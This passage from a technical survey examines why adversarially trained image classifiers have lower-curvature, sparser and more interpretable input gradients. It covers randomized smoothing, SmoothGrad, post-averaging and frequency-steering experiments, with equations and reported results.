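Later work has mostly looked for ways to get the same effect with less computation. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images gets worse as adversarial training continues. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) measures how much gradient explanations change under attack. On Imagenette, implicit curvature regularisation made explanations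 about as stable as an explicit penalty did, with roughly a quarter of the training computation.

The fall in curvature is the best evidence so far for the spectral explanation's claim that adversarial training removes high function frequencies. A ripple $a\sin(kx)$ has a slope of at most $ak$ and a curvature of at most $ak^2$, so fast ripples dominate the curvature even more than they dominate the gradient.

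The loss has curvature of its own, however. Take a two-class model with a linear score $w\cdot x$, and let $p$ be the probability it gives to the class with label $y=1$. Then

$$\nabla_x L=(p-y)\,w,\qquad H=p(1-p)\,w w^{\top}.$$

Dividing $w$ by ten while keeping $p$ fixed reduces the curvature a hundredfold, even though the score never oscillated. In this model the gradient points exactly along the direction of greatest curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured that alignment on CIFAR-10 and found that adversarial fine-tuning raised it from 0.43 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The curvature left in the robust network therefore looks much like that of a linear score passed through the loss. Some of the measured decrease in curvature could come from smaller logit gradients alone. Measuring the curvature of the logits would separate this effect from a decrease in the curvature of the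 logits themselves.

### Why an ℓ1 penalty favours sparse gradients

The first-order penalty also affects the pattern of the gradient, at least for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. A squared $\ell_2$ penalty pushes a weight towards zero with a force proportional to the weight's size, whereas an $\ell_1$ penalty pushes equally hard at any size and can drive a small weight to zero.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked this out for networks with a single layer. With labels $y=\pm1$ and a loss $h(-y\,w\cdot x)$ that rises as the prediction gets worse, the worst-case loss is exactly

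$$h\big(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 - y\,w\cdot x\big).$$

Suppose feature $i$ averages $a_i$ in one class and $-a_i$ in the other, and is independent of the other features within each class. Their theorem implies that a non-zero weight on this feature shrinks on average whenever $|a_i|<\varepsilon$. For example, if a feature averages 0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other, an attacker with a budget of 0.03 can reverse the signs of these averages, so relying on the feature does more harm than good.

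The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Chalasani and colleagues also tested deeper networks on images, using Integrated Gradients, an explanation method that averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the real one and multiplies that average by the difference between the two images. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1. The table shows the increase in this index over standard training, with an $\ell_1$ penalty on the network's weights for comparison.

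| Dataset | Model | Adversarial training | $\ell_1$ penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 0.081 | 0.022 |
| Mushroom (tabular) | Logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Spambase (tabular) | Logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.15 |

In logistic regression, the input gradient is a scalar multiple of the weights, so both penalties have nearly the same effect. In the image networks, making the weights sparse improved the explanations much less than adversarial training did.

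### A theorem for two-layer networks

Lunk and colleagues extend the argument to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled 0 and 1. They measure how far an attacker can push the output $f$ towards the wrong class, per unit of budget. For an image $x$ with label 0, this is

$$\frac{\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon} f(x') - f(x)}{\varepsilon},$$

and for label 1 it is the corresponding fall. Its average over the data is a nonlocal total variation, $\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f)$. ("Nonlocal" means that it compares outputs a finite distance apart.) The training objective is

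$$\text{clean loss} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f) + \lambda\,R(\theta),$$

where $R(\theta)$ is weight decay, half the sum of the squared weights.

The theorem describes what happens as the number of examples $n$ and the number of hidden units grow while $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink together. One permitted schedule has $n$ hidden units and $\varepsilon=\lambda=n^{-1/3}$, so a thousand examples give a budget of 0.1 and a million give 0.01. Along a subsequence, the minimisers then converge to a Bayes classifier, meaning a function with the lowest achievable expected loss. Among all such functions, the limit minimises

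$$\int \lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_*\,d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the data distribution, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of $\lambda$ to $\varepsilon$. The Barron semi-norm $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ is the smallest weight-decay penalty with which a two-layer network of any width could represent $f$. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the first term is the average $\ell_1$ norm of the output's gradient, which favours sparse gradients.

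In the limit, the gradient term only breaks ties between equally good functions. With cross-entropy there is usually no tie, because the best output at each input is the log-odds of the two classes. The theorem assumes that data can occur everywhere in the domain, which leaves a single optimal function regardless of the attack. With the absolute-error loss $|f(x)-y|$, ties occur where both classes are equally likely.

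Lunk and colleagues built a two-dimensional example with such a region, a central square with random labels. Standard training produced a highly irregular decision boundary there. Both their method and ordinary adversarial training produced boundaries with parts parallel to the axes, where the gradient has one non-zero entry. With $\ell_2$ attacks, the boundaries ran roughly diagonally. They trained these networks with cross-entropy and a budget of 0.24, so gradients tend to be sparse at finite budgets too, not only in the limit that the theorem covers.

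The theorem also leaves a considerable gap to everyday practice:

- Its objective equals ordinary adversarial training only for special losses, such as absolute error with outputs between 0 and 1. For other losses, Lunk and colleagues expect a penalty on the loss gradient instead of the output's gradient.
- It describes exact or nearly exact minimisers, which gradient descent may not find.
- It requires weight decay and the adversarial penalty to shrink at the same rate.
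- It covers one hidden layer. The Barron space has no established counterpart for deep feedforward networks, although the researchers expect their results to extend to deep residual networks.

### Sparsity in trained image classifiers

To test whether the prediction holds for deep networks anyway, they trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with several $\ell_\infty$ budgets and five random seeds, keeping weight decay fixed. Adversarial training lowered the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient and raised the share of entries below fixed thresholds, even at small budgets where clean accuracy stayed close to that of standard training. ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet showed the same trends.

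A fixed threshold confuses sparsity with size, because dividing every derivative by a hundred also puts more of them below it. The researchers therefore added Hoyer's measure, which ignores size:

$$\text{Hoyer}(g)=\frac{\sqrt d-\lVert g\rVert_1/\lVert g\rVert_2}{\sqrt d-1}.$$

It is 1 for a map with a single non-zero entry and 0 for a map whose entries all have the same magnitude. It also rose with the training budget on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

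In control runs on CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay without adversarial training barely changed the Hoyer value. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks made the network more robust and lowered the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm, but the Hoyer value stayed about the same or fell slightly. These results are good evidence that the $\ell_\infty$ attack itself produces the sparsity.

The increase in sparsity can be modest in absolute terms. For two-layer networks that distinguish frogs from ships, the Hoyer value was about 0.12 after standard training, with or without weight decay. It was 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the total-variation objective. A large map of independent Gaussian noise scores about 0.20, so the robust maps were about as sparse as the noise, while the standard maps were unusually even in magnitude. In the ImageNet models, too, very few derivatives were exactly zero, though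 most were close to it.

The $\ell_1$ penalty may not be the only reason adversarially trained models have many input derivatives near zero. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared their gradient-penalised Swin with the adversarially trained one on 1,000 images. To first order the two methods penalise the same norm, yet the adversarially trained model had more derivatives very close to zero, although its average was slightly higher. Almost all of the difference was in the green colour channel, and they could not establish why.

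### Sparse or spatially smooth

Sparsity and spatial smoothness can occur together, separately or not at all. The table gives values for artificial maps of 224 × 224 pixels.

| Gradient map | Hoyer sparsity | Energy by image frequency |
|---|---|---|
| One bright pixel | 1 | Even across all frequencies |
| Soft round spot (Gaussian, standard deviation 10 pixels) | 0.85 | 99% below 8 cycles |
| Independent Gaussian noise | 0.20 | Even across all frequencies, on average |
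| Uniform grey | 0 | All at zero |
| Chessboard | 0 | All at the highest |

A robust model's map could therefore look cleaner because it is sparser, because it is smoother, or both.

Sparsity can't be the whole reason. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) saw the outlines of objects in the gradient maps of robust ImageNet classifiers. These classifiers were trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, using settings that *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) describes and reuses. Lunk and colleagues found no gain in sparsity from $\ell_2$ training, although they tested it only on CIFAR-10.

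Bansal and colleagues call the maps smooth, but their evidence is that the maps show visible outlines and change little when noise is added to the input. This stability is closer to low curvature than to spatial smoothness.

Chen and colleagues measured total variation in the networks' convolution filters, not in their gradient maps. They used the image-processing measure, which adds up the differences between adjacent values, whereas total variation in the two-layer theorem concerns changes in the output as the input moves. Adversarial training lowered the average from 110.20 to 63.59 in AlexNet and from 36.53 to 22.79 in GoogLeNet, two older convolutional networks, but raised it slightly in a ResNet-50, from 18.35 to 19.96. Total variation also falls when the weights merely shrink, so even the two decreases are uncertain evidence of smoother patterns.

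The gradient spectra of Maiya and colleagues, described in the previous section, are still the best evidence on spatial smoothness. Together with the sparsity measurements, they suggest that $\ell_\infty$ training makes maps both sparser and smoother, with a clear change in smoothness on CIFAR-10 and a smaller one on ImageNet. Maiya and colleagues do not report sparsity and Lunk and colleagues do not report spectra, so we cannot tell which property changes more in any one model.

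A penalty that ignores image frequency can still produce a smoother map, because the data do not treat all frequencies alike. Fisher's linear discriminant, discussed earlier, gives a component with $q$ cycles a weight proportional to $q$ when the class difference falls as $1/q$ and the variance as $1/q^2$. Adding a squared $\ell_2$ penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the gradient is equivalent to adding $\lambda$ to every variance, so the weight becomes

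$$w(q)\propto\frac{1/q}{1/q^2+\lambda}=\frac{q}{1+\lambda q^2}.$$

Without a penalty, the weight of a component with 50 cycles is 50 times that of a component with one cycle. This ratio falls to 1.9 with $\lambda=0.01$ and 0.04 with $\lambda=1$, because the penalty discourages the large weights that fine detail requires. The map becomes smooth even though the classifier is always linear and has no high function frequencies to remove.

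An $\ell_1$ penalty has less of this smoothing effect. If two neighbouring pixels are always equally bright, their weights affect a linear classifier's output only through their sum. For a given sum, the $\ell_2$ norm is smallest when the two weights are equal, which makes the map locally smooth. The $\ell_1$ norm is the same for every split between non-negative weights, even if one weight is zero. In a linear model, $\ell_2$ training should therefore favour smooth maps, while $\ell_\infty$ training should favour sparse ones that may be rough. Maiya and colleagues used $\ell_\infty$ training, and their robust models' gradients still moved towards lower frequencies, so the $\ell_1$ penalty alone probably does not explain why their maps are smooth.

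## Does changing frequency bias change robustness?

Most of the measurements so far compare models that already differ in robustness. These comparisons can't show that frequency causes the difference, because the models' training methods change many other things too. A causal test has to change the frequencies deliberately and then measure robustness. Averaging a model's output over random noise is a good starting point, because it removes high function frequencies by construction.

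### One filter with two effects

Let $f(x)$ be one output of a classifier, such as the probability of "cat". If we add independent Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value and average the output over the noise, we get a new function:

$$f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[f(x+\eta)\big].$$

To find its spectrum, write $f$ as a sum of waves $e^{i\omega\cdot x}$, as before. The average of a single wave is

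$$\mathbb E\big[e^{i\omega\cdot(x+\eta)}\big]=e^{-\sigma^2\lVert\omega\rVert^2/2}\;e^{i\omega\cdot x}.$$

Each wave keeps its direction but loses amplitude, and higher-frequency waves lose a larger share. With $\sigma=0.25$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a wave with a frequency of 4.7 radians per unit of brightness loses half its amplitude. In the earlier example, $\sin x+0.01\sin(1000x)$, the slow wave keeps 97% of its amplitude and the ripple practically disappears.

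The averaging also limits the gradient. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, write it in two ways, using a result called Stein's lemma:

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E\big[\nabla f(x+\eta)\big]=\frac1{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[\eta\,f(x+\eta)\big].$$

The right-hand side contains only outputs of $f$, not its derivatives. Along any direction, the noise has an average absolute size of $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so if $f$ stays between −1 and 1, the slope of $f_\sigma$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma\approx0.80/\sigma$. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) derives this bound in the same way. If $f$ is a probability, subtracting 1/2 puts it between −1/2 and 1/2 without changing the gradient, which halves the limit to $0.40/\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.5$, an $\ell_2$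 perturbation of size 0.5 can change the averaged probability by at most 0.4, however erratic the original network is.

The other form, $\mathbb E[\nabla f(x+\eta)]$, is a well-known explanation method. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed making $n$ noisy copies of an image, computing the gradient map of each copy and averaging the maps:

$$\hat M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla f(x+\eta_i).$$

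*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) points out that this becomes the exact gradient of $f_\sigma$ as $n$ grows. A SmoothGrad map of the original network is therefore the ordinary gradient map of the averaged network. The identity fails if we take absolute values of the derivatives before averaging, and it requires the same output on both sides. People often apply SmoothGrad to logits, which are unbounded, so the limit on the slope doesn't cover them.

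This is the strongest case for the spectral explanation, because a single low-pass filter both limits the gradient and gives a map that people tend to find cleaner. But the filter acts only on function frequency. Its factor $e^{-\sigma^2\lVert\omega\rVert^2/2}$ depends on the length of $\omega$ and not on its pattern, so averaging does not guarantee a spatially smooth map. For example, let $f$ be 1 when $m\cdot x>0$ and 0 otherwise, where $m$ is a picture of norm 1. The averaged function is $\Phi(m\cdot x/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and its gradient map is always a multiple of $m$, even if $m$ is a chessboard pattern.

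Averaging guarantees low curvature. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that if the original gradient's length never exceeds $B$, the SmoothGrad map changes by at most $B/(2\sigma)$ per unit of distance between inputs.

Averaging leaves a linear function unchanged, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) prove in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that it also leaves the decisions of a two-class linear classifier unchanged. This is consistent with the limit on the slope. Suppose an image lies 0.05 from a linear decision boundary and $\sigma=0.5$. The classifier gives the right answer on $\Phi(0.1)\approx54\%$ of noisy copies. The averaged probability changes slowly, but it starts so close to one half that a perturbation of size 0.05 can still reverse the decision.

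### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues used the averaging as a defence with a proof of robustness. Their smoothed classifier returns the class that a base network chooses most often for noisy copies of the image. If the base network chooses the top class with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, no $\ell_2$ perturbation smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

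can change the answer. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, this radius is 0.64. The proof assumes nothing about the base network. Nobody can compute the two probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the researchers estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which left at most a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius.

The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet images, with the best $\sigma$ for each radius. Certified accuracy is the percentage of images that the classifier labels correctly, with a guarantee that no perturbation within that radius changes the label.

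| $\ell_2$ radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 49 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57 | 37 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57 | 19 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44 | 12 | 1 |

The guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including attacks designed with the averaging in mind. Salman and colleagues built such an attack by running PGD on the loss of the averaged probability. Earlier attacks had averaged the losses instead, which looks similar but had not worked well. For the correct class $y$, the gradient of the new objective is

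$$\nabla\big(-\log f_{\sigma,y}\big)=-\frac{\nabla f_{\sigma,y}}{f_{\sigma,y}},$$

which is the SmoothGrad map of the probability multiplied by a negative number. The best small $\ell_2$ step against a smoothed classifier therefore has exactly the pattern of its SmoothGrad map. When Salman and colleagues used the attack during training, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.

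Randomized smoothing also requires different training, however, which makes it hard to isolate the filter's effect. On a 224 × 224 colour image, noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a typical $\ell_2$ norm of about 194, far larger than any certified radius. A network trained only on clean images may misclassify most of these noisy copies, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base network on noisy images. Yin and colleagues' heat maps showed that noise training alone makes a network less sensitive to high image frequencies, so the robustness may come partly from the training and partly from the averaging.

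### The gradients of averaged networks

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, examined the gradients of a smoothed ResNet-50 with $\sigma=0.5$. They started from an ImageNet picture and took 300 gradient steps to raise the score of another class, staying within an $\ell_2$ distance of 40 from the original. The result looked like a noisy version of the original when they used a standard network, but had recognisable features of the target class when they used the smoothed network, much as it did with an adversarially trained one. At larger values of $\sigma$, the steps tended to produce one coherent object instead of scattered parts.

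The evidence is a set of pictures, and two details make them harder to interpret. First, the researchers followed the gradient of the averaged logit because it gave better-looking results than the loss of the averaged probability. The robustness guarantee applies to the averaged probability, so the pictures come from a slightly different function than the one it covers. Second, they estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies, but a single copy gave images that were only a little less developed. This suggests that the noise-trained base network already has fairly clean gradients, but doesn't prove it, because taking 300 steps with fresh noise at each step is also a kind of averaging.

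Kaur and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a more robust base network from Salman and colleagues, and saw no large difference in the images even though this network has much better certified accuracy.

Smilkov and colleagues had already varied training noise and averaging separately, on MNIST and on the ImageNet classifier Inception. Each made the gradient maps look cleaner, and the combination looked best. (Mehrpanah and colleagues later found that training noise had a negligible effect on expected frequency, but they measured a spectrum in other networks, whereas Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye.)

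Averaging without retraining would leave a linear model's map unchanged, so if averaging cleans up a map, some of the noise must come from a gradient that varies between nearby inputs. Smilkov and colleagues observed this variation directly. They moved an image along a line so short that the two ends looked identical, and the derivatives at one pixel fluctuated strongly along the way. For averaging, they preferred adding noise of 10% to 20% of the brightness range. They cautioned that the cleaner maps might have another cause, such as the added noise affecting some textures more than others.

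### Averaging without retraining

Lin and colleagues' post-averaging comes closer to testing the filter alone, because it leaves the trained network unchanged. It averages the network's output over a ball of radius $r$ around the input. In high dimensions, this is almost the same as Gaussian averaging with $\sigma=r/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. For an ImageNet VGG16, Lin and colleagues approximated the average with 361 points along 60 random directions, at distances of up to 30. If the inputs are scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 30 corresponds to $\sigma\approx0.08$.

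A PGD attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 reduced the original network's accuracy on 5,000 images from 72.5% to 0.1%. Post-averaging raised accuracy on the same attacked images to 70.5%, and accuracy on clean images fell only from 72.5% to 71.9%.

Lin and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to the defence. They generated the images against the original network and then tested the averaged network on them, so the results do not show how the averaged network would fare against an attack that uses that network's gradient. Some of the attacks were also designed to find the smallest change that causes an error. The resulting images lie just across the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can restore the right answer.

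A harder version of the test, in which the attack had to push the correct label out of the network's top five predictions, supports this concern. Post-averaging returned the correct label to the top five for 90% of the images, but ranked it first for only 32%. These attacks were not adapted to the defence either.

The experiment is still evidence about the original network. If the network had been linear around these images, averaging would not have changed its output, so it would have corrected none of the errors. These attacks must therefore exploit structure that varies over short distances, although other successful attacks may not.

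### Training with a weaker spectral bias

Another approach is to change the training algorithm. *Comparing Spectral Bias and Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Kammonen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) trains networks of the form $\sum_k\beta_k\cos(\omega_k\cdot x+b_k)$ with two algorithms. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the frequencies $\omega_k$ gradually. Adaptive random Fourier features repeatedly samples new frequencies and fits the amplitudes $\beta_k$ by least squares, so that the frequencies come to match those in the target function.

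They measured spectral bias as

$$\mathrm{SB}=\frac{E_{\text{high}}-E_{\text{low}}}{E_{\text{high}}+E_{\text{low}}},$$

where $E_{\text{high}}$ and $E_{\text{low}}$ are the remaining errors at high and low function frequencies. A value of 1 means that all the remaining error is at high frequencies, and 0 means that the two errors are equal. On a one-dimensional function with a sharp transition, gradient descent stayed close to 1 and the sampling method came close to 0.

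They then used both methods to train MNIST classifiers to the same accuracy. If high function frequencies cause fragility, the less biased classifier should be easier to fool. The results depended on the test:

| Noise added to test images | When training stopped | More accurate under noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random pixels | Chosen on clean images | Sampling method |
| All 784 pixels | Chosen on clean images | Gradient descent |
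| All 784 pixels | Chosen on noisy images | Sampling method |

The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10. The noise was random and didn't depend on the classifier, so although Kammonen and colleagues call it an adversarial attack, they didn't test either training method against a real one. Resistance to random noise can be a very poor guide to adversarial robustness. In the linear example from an earlier section, a worst-case perturbation shifted the output about 400 times as much as random signs of the same size. They also measured spectral bias only on the one-dimensional function, so the MNIST classifiers may not differ in the same way. The experiment shows that the training algorithm affects resistance to noise, but not that spectral bias is the reason.

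### Penalties and filters on image frequency

The remaining interventions act on image frequency. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) prove that the Fourier transform of the input gradient is the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients. The spectrum of a gradient map therefore shows how sensitive the output is to a small wave at each image frequency. They use this result to define a family of penalties that change a model's frequency bias, and report better accuracy on robustness evaluations.

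*Spectral Regularization as a Safety-Critical Inductive Bias*, from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, applies the idea to adversarial attacks. Its method, Fourier gradient regularisation, penalises only the high-frequency part of the input gradient during training. One way to write such a penalty is

$$L+\lambda\sum_{\lVert k\rVert>k_0}\lvert G[k]\rvert^2 ,$$

where $G$ is the Fourier transform of the gradient and $k_0$ is the cut-off. If the sum covered all frequencies, it would be proportional to the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient, the quantity that Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised. The Fourier version exempts the low frequencies.

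With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method more than doubled robustness under PGD with almost no loss of clean accuracy. This is the most direct support for the proposed link between a smoother gradient map and robustness, because the penalty acts directly on the map. But doubling robustness would mean little if it was close to zero to begin with. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' ResNet-18, for example, had only 0.2% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 before adversarial fine-tuning.

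PGD on the trained network attacks the complete defence, because the penalty is used only in training. However, gradient penalties can weaken the gradients that PGD follows without making the network robust, and the paper's abstract mentions no stronger or adapted attack. Attributing the gain to frequency would also require comparing the method with an equally strong penalty on low frequencies.

Researchers have also tried to make networks more robust by smoothing their convolution filters, as Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues (2023) propose in *Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization*. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) found that ordinary $\ell_2$ regularisation reduced high-frequency energy in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 more than threefold. The regularised networks were over 6 percentage points more accurate on blurred images, but they were sensitive to Gaussian noise,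 which covers all frequencies. Neither test measures robustness to adversarial attacks. Smooth filters do not seem necessary for that kind of robustness, since Chen and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 had slightly rougher filters than the standard one.

A simpler option is to blur the input. Let $B$ be a fixed blur and $f(Bx)$ the output of the combined model. By the chain rule, its input gradient is

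$$\nabla_x f(Bx)=B^\top(\nabla f)(Bx),$$

so the blur also smooths the gradient map, whatever the network behind it does. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels passes half the amplitude of a wave with 28 cycles across a 224-pixel image and 6% of one with 56 cycles. Li and colleagues (2023) reported that such a layer improves adversarial robustness. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* warns that it also changes the gradients that attacks use, which makes the source of the improvement hard to identify. A fair test has to differentiate through the blur and allow for weaker gradients. Even then, the attacker can still use low frequencies.

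In *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022) filtered inputs more selectively. For each image, they fitted a mask, much like Basile and colleagues' frequency maps, to a trained VGG11. Applying the clean image's mask to its adversarial version restored the network's original performance. This is not a usable defence, because it requires the clean image and the attack did not take the mask into account.

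The best choice of penalty also depends on the attacker's budget. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) found that for each type of attack it considered, a particular optimiser and a particular regulariser gave the most robust linear classifier. A frequency bias that helps against attacks in one norm may therefore not help against attacks in another.

### Steering networks towards chosen frequencies

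The most thorough intervention on image frequency is in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, by Shao, Ren and colleagues. They started with seven networks from earlier work, each trained with an extra objective that made its last internal layer resemble brain scans of people looking at pictures. Each network was aligned to a different region of the visual system, and those aligned to later regions were more robust.

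To find out which frequencies the networks relied on, the researchers took successful PGD perturbations at 4/255 and computed the share of their energy in each band. They then compared the changes in these shares with the gains in robustness across the seven aligned networks and three controls, which used random signals or brain responses to the wrong images. The table gives the four significant rank correlations they report, on a scale from −1 to 1.

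| Cycles per image | Correlation with robustness gain |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The band from 28 to 56 cycles is close to one that earlier work identified as critical for human object recognition. The models' ranking by energy in this band almost matched their ranking by robustness (correlation 0.98). The spectra were similar for other budgets, for $\ell_2$ attacks and for single-step attacks.

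To test whether either favoured band causes robustness, Shao and colleagues trained new ResNet-18 networks on images in which only the chosen band carried useful information. The Fourier transform of a picture gives each wave an amplitude and a phase, which sets the position of its peaks. Edges and shapes depend on how these phases line up. The researchers kept every amplitude but replaced the phases outside the chosen band with random ones. With a mask $M$ between 0 and 1, the new phase at each frequency is the angle of

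$$M\,e^{i\phi}+(1-M)\,e^{i\phi_r},$$

where $\phi$ is the original phase and $\phi_r$ a random one. Most conditions altered 30% or 50% of the training images. The test images were always intact.

Phase scrambling is a stronger manipulation than filtering. If a filter removes fine detail from some training images, the network can still rely on fine detail in the others. Scrambling leaves the detail in place but makes it uninformative, which discourages the network from using it. Shao and colleagues suggest this may be why the filtering method mentioned in the first section worked poorly.

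Steering networks towards the 28-to-56 band made them less robust, and stronger steering reduced robustness further. Steering them towards low frequencies had little effect or helped slightly. Steering them towards a combination of the two bands also left them less robust than the baseline. In a reverse test, the researchers scrambled only the target band. Scrambling the middle band reduced robustness, but scrambling frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced it more.

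The near-perfect correlation in the middle band therefore doesn't reflect a simple causal effect. The middle-band mask weakens this test somewhat, because it mostly preserves frequencies below the band used in the correlation analysis. The stated settings centre the mask at $2^{4.5}\approx23$ cycles, with half strength at 16 and 32. However, Shao and colleagues report that the networks' reliance on the target band rose as intended.

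A bias towards low frequencies can make a network more robust, but the gain is small for the size of the shift. In a separate comparison that matched the training of the brain-aligned networks, two low-frequency networks shifted their frequency reliance two to four times as far as the aligned ones. One was no more robust than any aligned network. The other, trained with a mixture of masks based on different amounts of blur, was as robust as the network aligned to the lateral occipital region, one of the later regions.

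Shao and colleagues evaluated all of these networks with $\ell_\infty$ PGD at budgets from 1/255 to 7/255. The steering changes only the training images, so PGD attacks the complete model, with no added layer to bypass. However, they did not use a stronger attack suite such as AutoAttack.

Shao and colleagues interpret their results to mean that steering teaches a network which frequencies to use but not what to extract from them. The steered networks' internal representations were mostly no more similar to brain activity than the baseline's. They suggest that robustness may depend on how the representations of different objects are arranged, and that the change in frequency reliance is a by-product.

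These findings bear only indirectly on adversarial training. The robustness to be explained came from brain alignment, and the intervention changed image frequency, not function frequency. The energy shares also add up to 100% for every network, so they don't measure the size of the gradient, which adversarial training reduces by a factor of 50 to 100 on ImageNet. A network steered towards low frequencies can have as large a gradient as before, with its energy in a different band.

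## Why robust models' gradients resemble objects

A network steered towards low image frequencies may have a smoother gradient map, but the map need not look like the object in the picture. Blurred television static has almost no energy at high image frequencies, but it shows only cloudy blotches. A pencil outline of a cat is easy to recognise, even though its sharp edges require high frequencies. Resemblance depends on how a picture's component waves line up, which the amplitude spectra in earlier sections do not record.

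Researchers call the resemblance "perceptually aligned gradients". In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju distinguish three observations that the term covers. First, robust models' gradient maps highlight features that a person would use. Second, following the gradient towards a class for many steps adds features of that class to the image. Third, SmoothGrad maps, which are the gradients of noise-averaged classifiers, look sharper than ordinary gradient maps. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, knew of no numerical measure of the property and judged it by eye. Researchers who wanted to explain it therefore had to choose something they could measure first.

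### Overlap between an image and its map

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured how much the map overlaps with the image itself. For a score $\Psi$, they define the alignment at an image $x$ as

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{\lvert x\cdot\nabla\Psi(x)\rvert}{\lVert\nabla\Psi(x)\rVert_2}.$$

The alignment equals the length of the image multiplied by the absolute cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient map. In a linear two-class model with $\Psi(x)=w\cdot x$ and a decision boundary at zero, the distance from $x$ to the boundary is $\lvert w\cdot x\rvert/\lVert w\rVert_2$. The gradient is $w$, so this distance equals the alignment. For an image with a Euclidean length of 200, the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary has length 2 if the cosine is 0.01 and length 20 if the cosine is 0.1.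 The chessboard classifier is fragile because the cosine between a chessboard map and any photograph is close to zero.

However, overlap measures resemblance only roughly. If a photograph's pixel values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, its cosine with a uniform grey map is about 0.89, although the map shows nothing. Subtracting the average brightness from the photograph reduces that cosine to zero. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that alignment depends on such choices and is not the same as interpretability. The argument is also exact only for linear models, whose gradient map is the same for every input and so cannot depict the individual object.

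Part of the argument carries over to ReLU networks without bias terms. Doubling the input of such a network doubles every logit, which implies $\Psi(x)=x\cdot\nabla\Psi(x)$. Let $g^\dagger$ be the difference between the logit gradients of the predicted class and its closest rival. The distance to the boundary, estimated from a linear approximation at $x$, is then exactly the alignment computed with $g^\dagger$. Real networks have biases, and people usually display the gradient $g$ of one logit instead of the difference. With both complications, the estimated distance $\tilde\rho$ satisfies only

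$$\tilde\rho(x)\;\le\;\alpha(x)+\lVert x\rVert_2\left\lVert\frac{g^\dagger}{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert_2}-\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2+\frac{\lvert\beta^\dagger\rvert}{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert_2},$$

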